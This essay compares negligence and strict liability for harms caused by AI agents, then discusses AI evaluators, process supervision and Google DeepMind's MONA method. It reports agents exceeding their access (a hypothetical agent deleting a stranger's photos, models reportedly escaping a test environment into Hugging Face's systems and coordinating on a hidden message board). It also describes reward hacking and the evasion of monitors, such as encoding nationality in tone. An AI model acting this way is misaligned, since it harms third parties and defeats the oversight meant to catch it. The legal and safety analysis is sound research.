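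The other reason is that negligence can give the victim an incentive to reveal how the injurer behaved. Suppose a dog bites someone, and the owner's insurance doesn't cover bites by a dog off its lead. Under strict liability, the victim gets paid either way and has no reason to say whether the dog was on a lead. Under negligence, the victim's compensation may depend on whether it was. Insurers told Lando that they often get useful information this way, and that homeowners, for instance, sometimes photograph building work as it progresses.

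An insurer might get around this by paying victims for information, but the law restricts payments to witnesses. It could also ask the victim's insurer, although in the European Union this requires the victim's consent. One insurer told Lando that companies quite often ask for it. Courts may let an insurer require its customers to follow precise public regulations, which reduces the work of listing forbidden acts.

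Premiums that rise after accidents are a more serious alternative, because the insurer then only needs to count accidents. Lando replies that a careful customer who happens to have several accidents will also pay more, so he still bears some of the risk he wanted to avoid.

In Lando's model, injurers who sometimes lapse in their care want insurance under both rules. The rules then work equally well as long as contracts cost nothing to write, everyone can see what the injurer did, and injurers' wealth doesn't affect their attitude to risk. Negligence does better if only the victim saw what happened and can report it cheaply, but not if nobody saw, because victims then have nothing to report. The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of Danish law and remarks from insurers.

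The argument matters much less for a large company that can pay for its own accidents. Shavell thinks employers may judge their employees' conduct with fewer mistakes than courts would. If he is right, strict liability moves the investigation from the court to an employer that knows more. But when a dog owner has an ordinary insurance policy, the investigation may move to an insurer that knows less than the court would have known.

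### The cost of the cases

Lawsuits also cost money. Under strict liability, every victim who can show who caused his harm has a claim, so a hundred injurers who take moderate care face up to about ten claims. Under a perfect negligence rule, they face none, because each victim knows he would lose. But a negligence case that does reach court costs more, because the parties have to argue about conduct as well as harm. Lando adds that the parties often interpret the vague standard differently, which makes litigation harder to avoid.

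When courts make mistakes, victims bring some claims they otherwise would not. In Shavell's example with random errors, a victim of someone who took moderate care has a 33% chance of winning 100, so he will sue if suing costs him less than 33. If the injurer took high care, the victim's chance is only 5%, and he will sue only if it costs less than 5.

Schwartz points out that injurers can avoid suits by taking enough care that suing them isn't worthwhile. If suing costs a victim 20, victims sue injurers who took no care or moderate care, but not those who took high care. High care then costs the injurer 5 instead of 5.45, so he has even more reason to choose it. If suing costs 40, victims sue only injurers who took no care. Moderate care then costs the injurer 3 and protects him completely, so he takes the optimal level of care even though courts are as unreliable as before.

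Legal costs can outweigh the cost of a wrong standard. If each claim costs the two sides and the court a total of *k*, the total cost under strict liability in the original example rises from 13 to 13 + 0.1*k*. A negligence rule that wrongly demands high care costs 14 if everyone obeys and nobody sues. Strict liability is therefore more expensive whenever *k* is above 10, which is a tenth of the harm. A dispute in which both sides hire lawyers could easily cost that much.

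This comparison favors negligence because it assumes that no victims sue. Suppose instead that four of the ten victims in every hundred cases sue, and that each negligence case costs three times as much as a strict liability claim. Negligence then costs 12*k* in legal work, against 10*k* for strict liability. If only three victims sue, it costs 9*k*. Theory can't determine how many victims will sue or how much more each negligence case will cost. Lando treats both effects as well known but gives no figures for either.

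## Courts deciding claims against AI developers

A shop owner asks an AI agent to free up space in his online storage. While looking for files to delete, the agent finds an access key that a wedding photographer mistakenly left in a public folder. It uses the key to open her account and deletes 40,000 photographs. The photographer sues the company that developed the agent's model. She had never heard of that company, the shop owner, or the company that built a storage tool around the model.

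This case is invented, but similar incidents have happened. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security evaluations.

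To decide the photographer's claim, a court would have to settle these questions:

| Question | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Did this agent delete the files? | Yes | Yes |
| Which of the companies and people behind it should answer for that? | Yes | Yes |
| Which test, safeguard or delay did the developer omit? | Yes | No |
| What would it have cost? | Yes | No |
| How much risk would it have removed? | Yes | No |
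| Would it have saved these files? | Yes | No |
| How much did the photographer lose? | Yes | Yes |
| Should she have protected her files better? | If the defendant raises it | If the law allows that defence |

### Proving negligence

Suppose the photographer argues that the agent should have asked its user for approval before deleting anything outside that user's account. Suppose also that people give the agent ten million tasks a year, one task in a million destroys a stranger's data, and the average loss is $50,000. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. The approval step would cost $250,000 a year, mostly in users' time. If it would prevent 80% of the losses, it would save $400,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so the developer was negligent to leave it out.

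But the verdict could depend on how carefully users read the pop-up message, since they may click "approve" without reading it. If the step prevents only 40% of the losses, it saves $200,000, and the developer was right to omit it. The photographer would also be unable to show that the step would more likely than not have saved her pictures.

She could argue instead that the developer should have delayed the release by two weeks for more testing. People would have kept using the previous version during those weeks, for about 385,000 tasks. If that version destroys a stranger's data in three tasks per million, the delay would have caused about 0.77 extra losses, or $38,000 of expected harm. The court has to weigh this harm, and any other drawbacks of the delay, against the harm that the extra tests would have prevented.

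The court also has to remember when the developer made its decision. If the developer released the model in March 2026 and the trial takes place in 2028, every agent may have an approval step by then, and jurors may struggle to believe that a careful company ever left it out. There may also have been no settled custom in March 2026 for the court to rely on. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) similarly says that negligence is harder to show while norms about reasonable safety practices are still emerging.

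Foreseeability is another difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developer negligence may be hard to prove because agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. Nobody at the company imagined a photographer's lost key. The law professor Anat Lior replies that courts can ask whether failures of this general kind were foreseeable, which they clearly were. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that this question helps establish a duty of care but objects that it doesn't settle how a court should divide fault between several parties.

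If the developer has kept the old model, an expert can put it in the same situation a thousand times, with and without a safeguard, and count the deletions. No such experiment could show how often a bargee would have saved the *Anna C*. The expert can also run the tests that the developer skipped. This evidence is most useful for deciding whether a precaution would have saved the photographer's files. It is less useful for estimating how often agents come across lost keys, or how users would have responded to a request for approval. To obtain it, the photographer would need access to the model, which belongs to the company she is suing.

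### Proving causation and loss

Under strict liability, the photographer can ignore all of this, but she still has to find out whose agent it was. Her storage provider may have a record that somebody used her key but nothing that identifies the model. Hugging Face had the same problem when it reported its intrusion to law enforcement without knowing the source. Mondaq, a legal publisher, reports that OpenAI's models appear to have been loose for about a week before anyone traced the attack to them. A photographer has fewer resources to investigate than an AI company, and she may never learn who the developer was unless it comes forward.

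Once the source is known, strict liability can save a lot of work. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, summarizes a follow-up investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR reported that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. A court applying strict liability wouldn't need to know what each of the 700 did, since they all came from OpenAI. A negligence court might have to read many of the messages to work out which safeguard would have stopped them. (If the agents had come from several developers, a strict liability court would have to sort them out too.)

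Strict liability doesn't automatically determine whether the developer, the deployer or the user of the photographer's agent should pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that a model's behavior depends on both the developer and the person using it, and that there are few precedents. The developer might argue that the user caused the loss by jailbreaking the model, or bypassing its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the developer should then have to prove who the user was, that he jailbroke the model, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. A court that accepts this defence in a strict liability case still has to judge the developer's care.

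Juries may also shift blame to the victim when they can't assign it to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. The participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the blame. In the second round, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the instances where people had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

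That range is too wide to show how big the problem is, and the participants answered alone online. But even a small shift could matter. Suppose a jury moves two percentage points of fault from the agent to the photographer because she left her key in a public folder. If she lost $50,000, most American states would reduce her award by $1,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a negligence claim, she would get nothing.

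The size of the loss depends heavily on backups. Wilk Auslander, another law firm, describes how the company PocketOS lost its data to an AI agent and recovered it from its cloud provider's backups, which the agent hadn't reached. If the photographer's provider has a copy, she has lost a few days' work. If it doesn't, she may owe refunds to dozens of couples, and a court has to decide whether a sensible professional would have kept her own copy.

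### Whether fault is too hard to prove

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the main advocates of strict liability for AI developers, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that courts ask narrow questions about care. For example, they ask whether the driver of an SUV was speeding, but not whether he should have driven a lighter car. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

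He gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides what it did, so a user taking reasonable care wouldn't have detected the theft. To prove negligence, the victims would have to show that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

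Weil helped design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which would make the developer liable in such cases, however careful it was. Claimants would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For these, if a jury would infer a state of mind from a human's behavior, the bill would have it presume the same about the AI system unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

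This would help the photographer a lot, because a person who used a stranger's key to delete her files would almost certainly have committed a tort. But under the bill the court still has to judge conduct, now the agent's instead of the developer's, and the photographer must also prove what two other parties could not have foreseen. That could be difficult if the shop owner had seen the agent enter other accounts before.

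Strict liability depends on tracing harm to a system. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil expects AI harms to be fairly, though not perfectly, traceable. He admits in *Your AI Breaks It?* that liability works badly for long, complicated chains of causation, such as when one lab's published research leads another to rush out a dangerous product.

Weil's proposal for catastrophes would require courts to estimate risks, as negligence does. A company can't pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, so Weil wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. The awards can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. To set an award, a court would have to estimate how likely an unprecedented disaster was and how bad it would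 have been. This seems harder than most estimates that negligence requires, and Weil recognizes that somebody still has to develop methods for it.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, which he thinks is flexible enough for general-purpose models and takes better account of the benefits AI brings to people other than the developer and its customers. But he accepts that breach is hard to prove, and proposes a "malfunction doctrine" borrowed from product liability. If a model behaves much like a human committing an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect of it, the claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

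Lior writes in the Axios article that "courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability." If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

The malfunction doctrine resembles *res ipsa loquitur* and has the same weakness. If safety techniques are still so unreliable that even careful developers' agents occasionally delete a stranger's files, a deletion is poor evidence that the developer was careless, and a jury might find for the developer. Weil's view that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem therefore supports strict liability but makes the malfunction doctrine look weaker.

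Yao is more optimistic about reconstructing what happened. An agent's *interaction log* records the instructions it received, the tools it used and any questions it asked. Yao wants courts to use the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. In one of his examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Heyneman had authorized the agent to approach the Forum, but a court could see from the log that it never asked him to approve the payment.

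Yao sorts interactions by how the human and the agent planned together. An agent that changes its own intermediate goals or acts without checking with the user is in "autonomous drift", which seems to describe what happened to the photographer. For such cases, he draws on strict product liability and the law on employees who abandon their assigned work.

Weil, Ramakrishnan and Yao would all have the court start from what the agent did. Under Weil's bill, the developer couldn't then escape liability by showing that it had been careful, but under Ramakrishnan's proposal it could still persuade the jury that it had been.

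A log is much better evidence of the agent's conduct than of the developer's. It can show that the agent used the photographer's key without asking anyone, but not whether two more weeks of testing would have revealed the agent's tendency to do this, or what that testing would have cost. If a log exists, the developer, the deployer or the shop owner has it, not the photographer, and an agent that tried to hide its actions may have damaged it. Yao would make forensic logging part of the standard developers must meet, which would help in future cases. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios, but a private claimant can hardly make such a request before she knows whom to sue.

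### Moving the burden of proof

Courts could adopt strict liability without legislation, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they are unlikely to do so under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) would still leave the matter to general common law, because legislators have to guess how a technology will develop. Others want legislation, and many of their proposals concern who has to prove what. These include a *disclosure duty*, which makes the defendant hand over evidence, and a *rebuttable presumption*, which makes the court treat a fact as true unless the defendant disproves it.

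EU Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.

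The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

In technically complex cases, a claimant who would face excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. This helps claimants substantially in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. It may make little difference where the ordinary test is already whether a fact is more likely than not to be true.

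Suppose the agent had deleted a retired couple's family photographs in the EU. Emptying a stranger's account when the user asked for more space in his own looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court might presume a defect without the couple having to prove one. They would still have to show that this agent did it and what they lost. The developer could try to rebut the presumption. In most member states, it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The court would then again face some of the uncertainty about what was knowable in March 2026, but the developer would have the burden of resolving it.

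The directive would not help the wedding photographer, because it doesn't cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes. It also applies only to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so an agent already on sale in March would fall under the old rules.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants in negligence, including businesses. If a claimant proved that a developer had breached a duty of care and that the AI's output had caused her loss, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the output. The photographer would still have had to show that the developer wrongly omitted the approval step, but not that the step would have saved her files. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence and presumed a breach if the defendant refused.

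The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats both directives as responses to how hard it is for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, describes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) renewed concern among members of the European Parliament that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected.

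American proposals address different facts. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from using the AI's autonomy as a complete defence, but the claimant still has to prove her case. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. It would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, so the photographer could recover her loss without first working out each company's share.

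U.S. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A law could do that in two different ways. It could let claimants win without proving that the developer was careless, as the Rhode Island bill would, which would remove the four negligence questions from the photographer's list. Or it could only confirm that developers owe a duty of care to strangers, in which case she would still have to answer all four.

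The SAFE AI Act was also still a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican backer. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If so, the photographer would have to prove what the model did to her, but apparently not that the developer had failed to take a precaution.

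Any rule that makes developers' records useful to claimants may also encourage developers to keep fewer of them. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody else can discover. The EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence only partly solves this, because a company can't hand over the results of a test it never ran. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate properly before anyone is harmed. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

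## AI evaluators who judge what the system did

Suppose someone had put an evaluator between the shop owner's agent and the photographer's account. The agent has found the lost key and is about to run a command that will delete 40,000 photographs. The evaluator has to allow the command or block it before there is any harm to measure.

### What the evaluator has to know

The evaluator first has to see what the agent is doing. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how much this matters with a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent should check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. The test included 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by putting a single fault into a correct run. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply to the customer was identical to the reply in the correct version. An AI judge that read only the customer's request and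 the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault. But it flagged the correct versions just as often, because it was reading the same text.

Mohammadi then gave the same model every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. It was much worse at checking the agent's reply, catching only 9 of another 50 runs in which the agent made the customer an invented promise. A smaller model with the same instructions was useless because it flagged every correct run too. Testing on 100 correct runs is too little to show that the larger model is ready for a real business. If 5% of runs are faulty and the model's true false-alarm rate is 3.6%, which the results don't rule out, only 55% of its alarms would be right.

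The evaluator also has to know what else the agent could have done, such as asking the shop owner first or emptying his own rubbish folder. An evaluator who doesn't know of a safer option may approve a dangerous one. If the system has knowledge that the evaluator lacks, the evaluator may also reject a good action. *MONA* gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. An evaluator who scored each move by what experts would have played would have marked it down.

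To judge negligence, an AI evaluator also needs a standard of reasonable conduct. Mohammadi's support desk had a written procedure, and a simple program with eight rules caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two kinds, which no rule covered. Without a written rule, an AI evaluator has to rely on the sense of reasonable conduct it picked up in training. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on ordinary people's legal judgements with AI models in place of the people. When the models judged negligence, they gave social conformity more weight than costs and benefits, as the human participants had. They were also better at identifying which facts matter than at judging how much each one matters. An evaluator like this might approve whatever agents usually do, which is a poor guide if agents are new or usually careless.

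Then the evaluator has to estimate the risk. Suppose asking the shop owner would take $1 of his time and prevent the loss, which averages $50,000 when an agent deletes a stranger's data. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above 1 in 50,000, so a rough estimate is usually enough. But an evaluator who knows only that the agent is deleting files to free up space might use the average risk for all tasks, say one in a million. The expected harm would then be five cents, and the evaluator would let the command run. The agent's records, though, show that the key came from a stranger's folder, which makes the loss almost certain.

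*Counsel* (2026), a dataset of AI judgements about agents' steps, avoids this gap by giving the judge the same information the agent had at each step and nothing from later steps. The judge may still understand that information less well than the agent does.

Finally, the evaluator has to reach a verdict. To allow or block a command, it only needs to know whether the command is acceptable. Training an agent usually requires a score for each action, so the evaluator must also judge how much better one acceptable action is than another.

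### Comparing two options

A critic can do part of the evaluator's work by naming one better alternative, much as a plaintiff's lawyer names a precaution the defendant didn't take. If the critic proposes asking the shop owner before deleting the files, the evaluator only has to compare that with deleting them now.

AI evaluators can misjudge an agent's actions. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) showed AI models a faulty step by an agent alongside a person's correction of it, and asked which was better. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, was right 80% of the time, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 58% of the time. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

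*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw an AI model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. Debate is a more elaborate form of AI critique, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a less capable judge. Its supporters hope that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend. In a prover-verifier game, a capable model writes solutions that a weaker model must be able to check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this on grade-school mathematics and found that it made explanations easier to check but modestly reduced accuracy.

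An evaluator who compares two options learns only which is better. If the agent proposes deleting all the photographer's pictures and the critic proposes deleting half, the evaluator will correctly prefer the critic's option, and the photographer will lose 20,000 pictures. The critic may also know less than the agent and fail to think of anything better.

Recchia and colleagues point out that a capable model may recognise the right answer from patterns it can't put into words. If training rewards it for winning debates, it may learn to choose the answer that is easiest to defend instead. Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and most studies have checked only the verdict. To find out whether a judge spotted the real flaw, researchers need examples in which experts have already marked it, and these are slow and expensive to produce.

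### Training on each step

*Process supervision* gives a model feedback on each step of its work, while *outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers usually collect labels, train a second model to predict them, and use this *reward model* to score new work.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using grade-school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They gave people a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. They counted the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect. After removing unreliable labels, they had 9,856 left, from 1,560 solutions.

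The study measured answer error, which is the share of problems the model got wrong, and reasoning error, which is the share of its *correct* answers that contained at least one wrong step.

| How they trained the model | How they chose among its solutions | Answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On correct final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On people's written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
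| On correct final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On people's written steps | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On people's written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on people's steps changed the answers little but the reasoning a lot. The reasoning figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 4.4% figure would fall to 0.6% if both raters had to find an error and rise to 8.3% if one was enough.

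Surprisingly, the predictions of the reward model trained only on outcome labels agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels. This may hold only for simple arithmetic, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger comparison, run at OpenAI with GPT-4 and competition mathematics. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current reward model had rated highly, because labelling those improved the model more. The final training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

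A reward model trained on individual solution steps picked one of 1,860 generated solutions to each of 500 new problems, and its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained on outcomes did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on steps scored 72.9%, the model trained on outcomes scored 63.8%, and the most common answer scored 61.3%.

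The reward model scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, scores about 60%, and one with twenty scores about 36%. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly penalises long solutions.

Their main comparison wasn't a fair test of the two kinds of feedback, because the reward models had learned from different solutions. So they ran a smaller one in which the large step-trained reward model took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of feedback:

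- whether the final answer was correct;
- whether every step was correct, given as a single verdict on the whole solution;
- which steps were correct, up to the first mistake.

The third kind of feedback worked best and the first worst. Lightman and colleagues call the first two outcome supervision and consider the second the more relevant baseline. But the second kind requires the evaluator to judge every step, even though the report is short. It resembles a jury's verdict that a defendant was negligent, which doesn't say what he should have done. The gap between the first and second kinds shows the benefit of not rewarding right answers that came from bad reasoning, and the gap between the second and third shows the benefit of saying where the mistake was.

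The labellers in these studies also knew more than an evaluator who approves actions in advance. Uesato and colleagues gave their labellers a full solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer to help them resolve misunderstandings. Neither study shows how well people judge steps when nobody knows the answer yet.

ToolComp made the same comparison for agents that use tools such as a search engine, a calculator and stock data. People checked each of the agent's steps and rewrote the bad ones before it continued. The resulting dataset has 485 tasks and 1,731 step labels. Nath and colleagues trained reward models on separate data labelled by an AI model, then had them pick the best of several attempts at each task. The reward model trained on steps was more accurate than the one trained on outcomes, by 19% on attempts by a basic model and 11% on those by a model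 already trained for such tasks.

### Whether step scores add anything

Someone who already knows how a task turned out may not need a score for the steps. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured how much such a score adds. They had AI agents write tests for known software bugs without seeing the fixes. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes once it is fixed. The researchers could see immediately whether a test ran and failed on the faulty code, and they later used the real fixes to find out which tests were good. Only 208 of the 1,255 attempts produced a good test.

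The researchers measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a random good attempt above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. A prediction from the visible result and the cost of the attempt scored about 0.83. Adding step scores from an AI judge with 32 billion parameters (a common measure of a model's size) raised the score by 0.05. Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters produced no detectable improvement. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, captured most of what the largest judge added.

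Judging the steps helped most when the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed as they should on the faulty code, 42% of those with above-median step scores were good, compared with 17% of the rest. All these judges are small by current standards, and a stronger one might help more.

Step scores can also mislead an agent that trains on them. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that they avoid this exactly when the actions with the highest total step scores also lead to the best final outcome. Suppose a support agent can issue a refund in three steps, or first do five correct but unnecessary lookups. If every correct step earns a point, the agent will learn to take all eight steps, and the customer will wait longer. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that the models that score steps can be biased and exploitable, whereas an outcome check is hard to cheat if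 the checker is reliable. It therefore combines step scores with an outcome check.

### What the labels cost

In the mathematics experiments, a program could check a final answer with almost no effort, but a person had to read the steps. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and discarded about a quarter of them, including those used for quality control. If each label took 30 seconds, the work would have taken about 9,000 hours, or four and a half years for one full-time person. Labellers could start the main part only after agreeing with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. In one of the smaller experiments, labels on solutions chosen because they fooled the reward model were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

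AI judges are much cheaper. Yan and colleagues ran 20,825 evaluations, which used a total of 42.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 2.8 million of output. Each evaluation averaged about 2,000 tokens of input and 130 of output, which costs very little. Accuracy is a bigger problem than expense with judges like these.

Researchers have also found ways to label steps without asking anyone to judge them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only labels for whole solutions to train a model to check steps. It describes earlier work that used Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes the same partial solution many times. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed from the point before a step and only 20 of 100 succeed from the point after it, the step was probably a mistake. Judging that one step takes 200 runs. The score also measures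 what follows the step, so it isn't really a judgement of conduct.

### Approving actions without seeing the results

MONA avoids labels of that kind on purpose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards later as well as now. Call the reward at step *i* *rᵢ*, and let *γ* be a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent tries to maximise

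*rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …*

An agent can therefore gain by using an early step to make a later evaluation easier to fool. MONA drops all the later terms and replaces them with the overseer's approval, *aᵢ*, so the agent maximises only

*rᵢ + aᵢ*

An overseer who approves an action is forecasting its results without having seen them. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can recognise.

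The researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings designed so that an agent could raise its score by cheating. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

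In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor that read the whole rewritten text found almost no mention of it. In one example, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it could tell from the tone which one to reject. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect the decisions.

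The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box falling in. An agent with ordinary training blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in to earn double the reward, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in only one.

In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same feedback, including a score for the first step. So step-by-step feedback doesn't prevent this kind of cheating if the agent also gains from what happens later. The settings were artificial, though, and the loan result is weaker evidence than it first appears that the model learned to evade a monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

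MONA depends on the overseer's foresight. In the grid setting, the researchers took the overseer's forecasts from a known good plan and added random errors. The agent did what they wanted more reliably when the forecasts were better. When the forecasts were very poor, the agent could finish the task only if it also learned from rewards several steps ahead, and looking further ahead made cheating more likely.

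Cheating can return when approval depends on a real result instead of a forecast. In another version of the loan test, a separate, fixed copy of the model decided each rewritten application, and the agent's approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. An expert forecaster might cause the same problem. MONA describes an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. If traders notice the hidden clue, they will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will unknowingly reward the agent for cheating.

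The method also can't stop an agent from fooling the overseer with a single action. In the programming test, the model could still have written code that printed the expected answers. And the agent has no reason to learn a good strategy its overseer doesn't recognise as good, such as AlphaGo's surprising move. For these reasons, MONA recommended the method for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check, and advised developers in 2025 to try better monitoring first.

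### When the evaluator knows the result

Knowing the outcome affects workplace appraisals as well as mock trials. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors rated the same diagnostic decisions 6.26 out of 10 on average when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

Results also affect AI judges' ratings. Yan and colleagues had their largest judge rate the quality of the agents' work. When they also told it whether each test had run and failed on the faulty code, its accuracy at picking out good tests rose from 0.728 to 0.831. Showing it the correct fix made no clear difference.

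Telling the judge the visible result made its scores better predictions, but nearly all of the gain came from repeating that result. Adding these scores to a prediction that already used the result and the cost raised its accuracy by 0.056, about the same as the 0.050 from the judge that hadn't been told. A company that combined such a score with the result would be counting the result twice while believing it had also checked the agent's conduct.

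*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a related failure called fallacy oversight, in which AI judges may ignore faulty steps when the final result is correct. Its example is the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is right, but the same reasoning would make 3.1 larger than 3.88.

An AI evaluator's training data may include the outcome of a decision even if nobody reveals it to the evaluator. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests models on dated decisions, such as proposing trades as if it were September 2008. A model trained on accounts of the financial crisis can use that information without mentioning it. A company that uses a new model to review old decisions could have the same problem.

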